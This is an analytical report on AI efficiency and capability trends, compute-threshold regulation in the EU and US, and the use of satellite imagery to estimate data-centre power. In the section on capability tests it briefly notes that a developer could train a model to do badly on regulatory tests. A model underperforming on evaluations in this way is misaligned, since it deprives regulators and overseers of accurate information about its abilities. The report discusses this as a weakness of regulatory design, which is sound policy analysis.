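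*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) supports the link between size and knowledge with a different test. It asked 38 models about scholarly references and found that recall depended on the number of parameters and on how often a topic appears in the training data. The gains from larger models were mostly on rarer topics.

Li's method probably exaggerates how closely knowledge follows model size, because it discards questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The result shows that the densing law doesn't extend to rare facts, though the law may still hold for the benchmarks used to establish it. A forecast of memory needs therefore depends on what the model has to do.

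Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. A developer can therefore add knowledge without adding much arithmetic or energy use per token, but the extra parameters still need memory. A small model can look facts up instead of storing them, but reading the search results takes extra tokens, which also use energy.

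## Whether efficiency gains come before or after capability jumps

A model that matches an old score with less compute or energy necessarily comes after the model that first reached it, and the first system to do something new is usually expensive. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got a breakthrough result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and earlier models found very hard. According to Gundlach and colleagues, running o3 at high effort cost about $3,000 per task. If that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as prices at a fixed score did on other benchmarks, the same result would cost $300 to $600 per task after one year and $30 to $120 after two. Prices can fall much faster than that. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on competition maths, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

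The ECI shows the same order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 45 days later. Opus 5 was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and the smaller o3-mini scored 141.5, also 45 days later. An analyst comparing the dates in these two cases would conclude that capability jumps predict efficiency gains, the reverse of the order required for a leading indicator.

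Record-holding models tend to get more expensive to run, so a forecaster tracking the best model's energy use would often see efficiency get worse just as capability improved. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, scores on graduate-level science questions improved only about half as fast when they held the price fixed. Price made much less difference on competition maths and software engineering, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than scores at a fixed price.

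### How cheaper runs could lead to the next jump

Efficiency gains could still come first if developers use the energy they save on existing abilities to create new ones. The most direct way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. More efficient inference allows more attempts per joule. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that developers get feedback on their changes more slowly when models cost more to run.

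Cheaper runs also help research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or customers. AI agents now do part of this research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. But customers compete for the same chips, and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, as Bogaart and colleagues noted in June 2026.

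This route probably played a small part in the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. By the previous section's rough estimate, the energy needed for a fixed score has fallen a little over fourfold a year, which is only a fifth of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest must have come from giving reinforcement learning more chips and time, which was easy while it used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining.

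Developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at that rate for long. In early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could do so for no more than another year or two. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of their chips, further growth has to come from more hardware or more work per joule. Efficiency may therefore predict capability better in the next few years than it did in 2024, and a test on past data could understate its predictive value.

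### What each forecaster would have predicted

Imagine two forecasters, one who watches training compute and one who watches the energy needed to reach existing scores.

Both forecasters would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Before September 2024, the best ECI score was 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 when it was released that month, and o1 reached 142.7 in December. The trend for non-reasoning models was then about 134, and the compute forecaster would have expected a score close to that. Even perfect figures would hardly have helped, because reasoning training cost so little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI uses illustrative costs of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for the stages after it.

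Before OpenAI released o1, someone forecasting AI progress from energy efficiency would have known that each token was taking less energy to generate, which made long answers more feasible. But they could not have told from that trend that OpenAI had found a way to make long answers useful. When o1 came out, its long answers raised the energy used per task.

The efficiency forecaster did better on OpenAI's next two big releases. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and scored 137.6 on the ECI, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that estimate predicted. So the compute forecaster was about right on GPT-4.5.

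GPT-5 followed in August. According to the news site Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. OpenAI probably used less than it had for GPT-4.5. A forecast based on that amount of training compute would have been below 137.6, but GPT-5 scored 150.0.

Epoch AI explains the result with the same illustrative costs. New reasoning methods let a developer spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages to get performance that had previously cost $202 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one.

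The efficiency forecaster had public evidence of such savings seven months before GPT-5. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7, higher than GPT-4.5 would a month later. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which had used ten times less training compute than Meta's best Llama 3 model. This is the best example here of an efficiency gain that came before a capability jump, though it concerns compute for training and not joules per task. (R1 was itself catching up with o1.)

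However, neither forecaster would have beaten a straight-line extrapolation. A line fitted to Epoch AI's current scores for the five record-setting reasoning models before GPT-5 gives 150.5 on the day of GPT-5's release. Extrapolation also worked for GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 in September 2026, and Epoch AI's trend line for that week was at 165.8.

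The ARC-AGI result would also have surprised both forecasters. Outsiders had no reliable figure for o3's training compute. They could have measured the cost of getting lower scores on the same puzzles, but they could not have predicted from that that OpenAI was about to spend $3,000 on each one. A forecaster needed to know how far extra reasoning would raise the score and how much OpenAI was willing to pay for it.

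### The record that beat the trend

Extrapolation was less accurate in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the trend line was at 168. Training compute would also have predicted poorly, since most of that year's Claude models were trained with less compute than many estimates for GPT-4.5.

Some signs of efficiency gains appeared beforehand. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in June, Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, did better than other models at every price on a software engineering benchmark. Opus 5 followed in July with nearly the same ECI score as Fable 5 at a lower cost. A forecaster tracking efficiency might have expected faster progress as a result, although o3-mini had followed o1 as quickly as Opus 5 followed Fable 5, and the ECI then stayed close to its trend for more than a year.

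Fable 5.2 costs less per token than Fable 5.1 and produces output up to 30% faster (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), but it is expensive per task. It used almost four times the median number of tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

Faster research may be a better explanation for the jump. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI was helping Anthropic's researchers find improvements sooner, both capability and efficiency would have risen faster. The two would then share a cause, and one could appear to lead only because Anthropic released a cheap model before an expensive one.

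How far Fable 5.2 beat the trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the trend line to the scores it had on 1 September, but GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 overtook it. If other recent models' scores rose as much, Fable 5.2 beat the trend by about three points instead of six.

### Why two steady trends can't be told apart

More episodes like these would help, but a longer run of steady growth would not. Suppose capability depends on compute and efficiency in this way:

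**ECI gain = a × factors of ten in training compute + b × factors of ten in efficiency**

Training compute grows 5× a year, which is 0.70 factors of ten. Say efficiency, measured by the energy needed for a fixed score, improves 4× a year, or 0.60 factors of ten. The ECI rises 14 points a year. Very different values of a and b fit these numbers equally well:

| | a | b | Yearly gain now | If compute growth slows to 2× | If efficiency growth slows to 2× |
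|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Both matter equally | 10 | 11.6 | 14 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Only efficiency matters | 0 | 23.3 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

All three rows predict 14 points for every year in which both trends hold, so ten years of such data would be no more informative than two, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

The effects of release date and price are hard to separate in real data. Gundlach and colleagues modelled record scores on the science benchmark, first using release date alone, then adding the price of running the model. Date alone explained 97% of the variation among the seven record holders, and adding price left that figure unchanged. On competition maths, with five record holders, the estimated effect of price was negative, as if models that cost more to run performed worse. Such results are typical when two explanatory variables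 rise together and there are few data points.

The predictions differ when one trend changes pace. If growth in compute fell to 2× a year while efficiency kept improving 4×, a gain of 6 points over the next year would favour compute and a gain of 14 would favour efficiency. A result in between would be hard to interpret because scores scatter around the trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for November 2026 ran from 3.5 points below the trend to 6 above it, so one year of data would probably not distinguish a gain of 10 points from one of 14.

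A compute slowdown may not be a clean test, since it would probably slow algorithmic progress too. If that cut efficiency growth to 2.5× a year, the prediction in the bottom row would fall from 14 points to about 9. A change in how operators run models would be a cleaner test. If a new method let them store parameters in fewer bits without losing accuracy, energy per task would drop at once, while the training compute of existing models would stay the same.

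The clearest break in the capability trend so far came in 2024, when growth in the ECI frontier more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14. Training compute for the largest runs kept growing about 5× a year, but it grew much more slowly for the leading models. Two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of them still used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5× a year would have meant about 56 times. This is strong evidence against training compute as the only predictor of capability. There are too few energy measurements from before mid-2025 to show whether efficiency sped up first.

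The date of the break is also unclear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. An indicator that moved in July 2024 would have come three months before the break or three months after it, depending on which date is right.

### A fair test

A better test would start with three figures each quarter: the best ECI score to date, the training compute of the frontier models, and the lowest energy at which any model now matches the best score as of a year earlier. Researchers would compare that energy with the lowest energy for the same score a quarter before. They could use open models for both energy measurements, because these usually match a record well within nine months.

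The forecasting formula would be:

**ECI gain over the next two quarters = c + a × recent growth in compute + b × recent growth in efficiency**

Setting a and b to zero gives plain extrapolation. Setting only one to zero tests the other indicator alone, and keeping both tests the two indicators together. Researchers would fit all four versions on early quarters, forecast two quarters ahead, add a quarter and repeat. Efficiency would count as a useful leading indicator if it forecast better than extrapolation alone and if adding it to the compute-only version reduced the errors. Running the test in reverse, with ECI gains predicting later efficiency gains, would show which predicts the other better.

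Each forecast should use only the figures available on its date. Otherwise, revisions like GPT-6 Astra's three points would leak later information into it. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use energy or compute figures inferred from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a similar comparison, but of curves rather than indicators. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and judged them mainly on how well they predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined maths index, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

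Besides the date, the winning method in Epoch AI's contest used only whether a model could reason. Someone who noticed in late 2024 that developers had a new way to train models could therefore have improved on the old trend without measuring compute or energy. But no method in the contest used compute or energy, so the results don't show how either would have ranked.

The test proposed here would have very little data at first. Only nine quarters have passed since reasoning models arrived, and good energy measurements cover even less time. If researchers used the first five quarters to fit the formulas, they would have just three forecasts to score.

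Testing fields separately would help show whether efficiency gains come first. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's maths index and 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If efficiency started improving faster in maths a few months before record maths scores did, while neither trend changed in software engineering, that would be much better evidence than two smooth overall trends. Convincing evidence would require several such cases.

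### When an ability will spread

Falling cost predicts much more directly when an ability will reach cheap or downloadable models. The expensive version already exists, so a forecaster only has to estimate when a cheaper one will follow.

The usual measure is a lag in months, which *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines as

**lag = release date of the open model − first date any closed model scored at least as well**

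Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026. It earlier estimated three months and 7 points. Eight points is about seven months of growth at the long-run rate, so four months may be slightly too low. The frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026, which explains part of the difference between four and seven months.

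How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from March 2026, a lag of 3.4 months. On the ECI it scored 152.0 in June, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed about seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on those with private questions. Open models may look closer than they are if their developers train them for well-known tests.

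The British government's AI safety institute estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its cybersecurity index.

An open model may still need a data centre to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models' scores within about a year. The delay may be longer for tasks that depend on rare facts, which small models have trouble storing.

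A forecast of when an ability will be affordable starts with its present cost. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. If the price of that performance falls 10× a year, it will reach $1 in about 17 months, and if it falls 5× a year, in two years. At the slower rate that Zhu found for 2025 and 2026, with prices halving each year, it would take nearly five years. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the cheaper version will come, but the date depends on which of these rates holds.

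## What falling costs do to compute thresholds

Several governments impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. This compute threshold stays the same while the largest training runs keep growing and the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Developers can therefore eventually produce an ability that once required training above the threshold without taking on the extra duties.

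### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Regulators can't examine every AI model, so they want to know before release which ones deserve attention. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it early and large amounts of it are expensive.

Companies know early that a model will pass the threshold because someone has to reserve the thousands of chips a large run needs. The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the authorities once it knows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that companies usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. They can then take precautions while the model is still in training, such as better security against theft, which they could not do if they waited for test scores.

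A developer can count training compute fairly easily. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. A cloud company can also check how many chips a customer ran, and for how long, without seeing the model.

The cost of training keeps most developers well below the thresholds. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7–10 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $70–100 million. Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that compute is also hard to game. A company can keep a model's benchmark score low without making the model less capable, but training the same design with less compute usually produces a weaker model.

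Better chips and algorithms make a given ability cheaper to reach, which weakens the link between the size of a training run and the danger of the resulting model. They don't make compute harder to count or predict.

### The rules in December 2026

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as pretraining, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

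A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can argue that the model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and the EU can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim calls the mention of hardware somewhat misplaced, because a better chip makes each FLOP cheaper without changing what a model can learn from it. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5,000 megawatt-hours on H100s. After five years of 40% annual gains in chip efficiency, the same run would take about 920, and the model would be no more capable. But cheaper FLOP let more companies reach 10²⁵, so hardware efficiency matters if the threshold is meant to single out only a few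 models.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change. The figure was apparently still 10²⁵ in late November, since a round-up of that month's EU meetings in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no amendment.

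The United States had a federal threshold for just over a year. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While the order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a threshold of 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed it.

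States have since revived the figure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish safety information when they release such a model and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶.

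### More models above the threshold

If training runs keep growing, a compute threshold that once covered only a handful of models will eventually cover many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly this will happen. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1× a year, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share between large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

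| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models the EU would regulate differs from these totals, because some will never be on sale in Europe and companies that modify other developers' models could add to the number.

Even the present count is uncertain. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Eight had no numerical estimate. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months, but a precise count would be hard because no leading model has a directly reported figure.

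The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP may have grown more slowly than expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ makes the lower end of that range look more plausible.

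A regulator needs staff to examine these models. The EU's evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 36 new models above 10²⁵ each year, or one per member of staff. With a threshold of 10²⁶, there would be about 21 new models each year.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. They think the law works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10²⁵ covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

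### Abilities that fall below it

A higher threshold makes it easier for dangerous abilities to escape. Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took C FLOP to train, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs only C ÷ gᵗ. The ability falls below a threshold T when this equals T, which gives

**years until escape = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)**

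Take C = 5 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. With T = 10²⁵, C is 50 times the threshold. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91 and that of 3 is 1.10, so at 3× a year the escape takes about 3.6 years. The faster estimates of g from the section on algorithms give much less time:

| Threshold | g = 3× a year | g = 10× a year | g = 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
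| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

Raising the threshold tenfold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, therefore gives up about two years of coverage at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

The formula gives the date when the most efficient developer could train such a model below the threshold, and most developers will take longer. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. If a small model matches a large one only by writing far more tokens, its training falls below the threshold, but each task may still need a lot of compute, which would limit how widely people can use it.

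If each generation of models needed more compute than the last, its new abilities would stay covered by a fixed threshold for longer. With C growing 5× a year and g at 10×, each generation's abilities would stay covered about 0.7 years longer than the previous generation's. The threshold would also cover more and more old models.

But this holds only while the most capable models also come from the largest training runs, and some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. They probably aren't frontier models under California's definition. Their escape time is zero because C was below T from the start. The EU's lower threshold may well cover the larger ones, since the outside estimate for Claude Opus 4.x is well above 10²⁵ FLOP.

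Developers could also stay below a threshold on purpose. Harned describes a company that trains a large model, never sells it in the EU, and uses it to teach a smaller one that takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The AI Act counts the compute for generating synthetic data, so the compute the large model uses to generate training examples would presumably count towards the small model's total. It is less clear whether the compute used to train the large model would count too.

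### Keeping, moving or replacing the threshold

Heim and the Institute for Law and AI's article would keep the threshold only as a first filter that triggers a closer look at a model. The developer's obligations would then depend on evaluations. Erben and colleagues ask whether the law is meant to show regulators what is coming or to catch every model with a given ability. If the aim is mainly to show what is coming, it does little harm when models below the threshold later gain an ability, because regulators have already studied it in the first model that had it. Erben and colleagues would use other rules for these cheaper models and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

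The main drawback of keeping the threshold is that regulators may never look at a record-setting model that took little compute to train. Erben and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them with later training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but GPT-5 was later a step in that direction. The EU can still classify such a model as risky on other grounds once someone notices it.

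#### Tying the threshold to efficiency

A threshold that fell as fast as algorithms improved would keep a given ability covered however cheap it became. The trouble is that nobody knows how fast to lower it. If the EU had done this from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, the threshold would now be:

| Assumed gain in efficiency | Threshold, December 2026 | Cost of a run that size |
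|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | about $300,000 |
| 10× a year | 10²² FLOP | about $8,500 |
| 60× a year | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about $40 |

The costs are based on the middle of Clark's range and don't account for any fall in chip prices since. At the fastest rate, the law would apply to hobbyists. Even a threshold of 10²³ would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most of those models are probably harmless, and the law would need an exemption for older ones.

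Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for their own experiments to measure efficiency, although they say that experiments at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive. They also assume, while stressing the uncertainty, that training compute is growing faster than efficiency. Ho's more recent best guess is that efficiency is growing 10× a year, which would be about twice as fast as compute and would weaken Erben and colleagues' case for raising the threshold.

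The threshold could instead follow the largest training run. If it were always a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, according to Kumar and Manning, which a small team could manage. In mid-2025, when the largest run was Grok 3's at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵, which would have included GPT-4.5 and left out GPT-4o. But a given ability would fall below this kind of threshold even faster than below a fixed one, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for the ability falls. One company's very large run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt its competitors from regulation, even if the resulting model was poor.

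#### Testing what models can do

Capability tests would address efficiency gains most directly, because a model that scores highly would be covered no matter how little compute it took. A proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, would combine scores on a varied set of benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability and use it to identify the most advanced models. For example, a threshold of 145 on Epoch AI's index would have covered GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 probably took more compute.

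However, a regulator would have the result only after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally. A developer could also avoid regulation by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests. The tests would need replacing as models improved. Some risks depend little on capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model, since a biased model does more damage when it has more users.

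#### Regulating large developers

A law could also put duties on companies above a certain size for everything they build. Developers could not then avoid the rules by making a training run smaller or splitting it into several models. This would fit the earlier finding that a company's total research compute may be a better guide to progress than its latest run. California's law partly takes this approach, using revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but only among those that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

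The weakness of this approach is that efficiency gains help small companies match the abilities of older models. At Clark's prices, training a model with the ability in the worked example first costs $350–500 million. Once the compute needed has fallen to 10²⁵ FLOP, a start-up with $10 million and no revenue could train one, and a law for large developers would not apply to that start-up. Such a law is therefore better suited to overseeing the frontier than to stopping dangerous abilities from spreading.

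All these options depend on companies telling the truth. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two calculations of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Efficiency gains make that last check less reliable, because outsiders may be unable to tell a new algorithm from a false declaration.

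### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Reporting rules can survive a fair amount of escape, but a ban on dangerous training runs could not. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that algorithmic progress could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. (Barnett works at MIRI, which also published the 60× estimate.)

Under one possible international agreement, governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check that other countries did the same. The agreement would work only if dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

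The escape formula gives a rough estimate of how long this would take. A single H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed for an ability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP fell 3× a year, it would drop to that level after nearly ten years. At 10× a year this would take 4.6 years, and at 60× it would take 2.6 years. These estimates assume that the model fits in the chip's memory, and faster chips would shorten all three.

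Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and rates only five of them, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. A government can, in principle, find smuggled chips and move them to a monitored site, but it can't make researchers forget a better method.

Governments could try to control finished models instead of training, but Barnett thinks this would be much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but a small cluster can run it. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. No developer can prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

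Barnett recommends measures short of a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. He also wants developers to have to report on their models' capabilities, and the United States and China to begin talks. If governments later restrained AI for more than a few months, Barnett thinks they would also have to restrict some research, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving.

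The formula probably exaggerates how soon developers could reach a given ability with training runs below the threshold under such an agreement. The estimates of g come from years in which training runs grew quickly. Some algorithmic progress depends on large runs, so banning them would slow that progress too. This makes Barnett's timetable less certain but his proposed agreement more workable, particularly if governments adopted it early.

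Delay can also help defenders. If the compute needed for an ability takes 1.7 years to fall below a threshold, companies and governments have that long to prepare, often with the help of the first model that had the ability. Erben and colleagues note that a model may stop being risky if other AI systems help defend against it. This argument is good in the case of software security, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine may take far longer than training another model with the same ability.

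Barnett may also understate the policies' drawbacks, which he describes as relatively small. If small buyers have to rent their chips, a few cloud companies gain a lot of power over who can do AI research. Restrictions on research would be even more intrusive, since better algorithms consist of ideas and code that also have harmless uses. Barnett concedes that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and verify, and he leaves their exact scope open. He also accepts that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance, such as those that rely mainly on liability or company reporting.

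Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same argument would have applied in 2020 and would apply in any future year, so it gives little guidance on how much to give up now. It supports cheap, reversible measures, such as registers of chip sales, much better than it supports restrictions on research.

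## What electricity and memory can tell an overseer

A developer can keep its FLOP count private but can't easily hide a large data centre. The biggest sites need grid connections or gas turbines, long rows of cooling machines and permits from local authorities, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of them. A government that doubts a company's figures for training compute could look for this physical evidence.

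### What outsiders can see

AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise by their cooling. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Operators have to remove the heat this produces, usually with outdoor fans that show up in satellite images. The images also show substations and rows of backup diesel generators. The generators need air-quality permits, which list how many there are and how much power each can supply.

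Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate a site's IT power, the power available to its chips and other computing equipment. Its researchers count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and width of its fans. Then they calculate

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole site. When the researchers know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each one needs, which is more reliable.

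Epoch AI used the fans on seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit showed. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook the building's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

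Images can also show when a company's announcements are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August. Also in April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

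### How quickly the largest sites are growing

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026. The trend rests on only six records, two of which Amazon's New Carlisle site set by breaking its own record, and the 90% interval for the doubling time is 8 to 13 months. More recent figures from Epoch AI put the largest site, xAI's Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts.

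Computing capacity has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3× a year. Since power grows 2.3× a year, computing per watt rises about 43% a year, close to the 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency. An overseer who watched only power would miss this part of the growth.

Construction gives an overseer some warning. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, it took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. The three sites due to set records in 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as good evidence of a slowdown, because the sample is small and its estimates of power and dates are uncertain.

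Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They assume that training compute keeps growing 4–5× a year and that chips keep improving by 40%. Training runs would lengthen by only 10–20% a year, so developers would need more power to keep up the growth in compute. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in May 2028. If the power of the largest site then grew 1.5× a year, the slower pace suggested by current construction plans, it would reach about 5 gigawatts two years later, or 12 at the historical rate of 2.3× a year.

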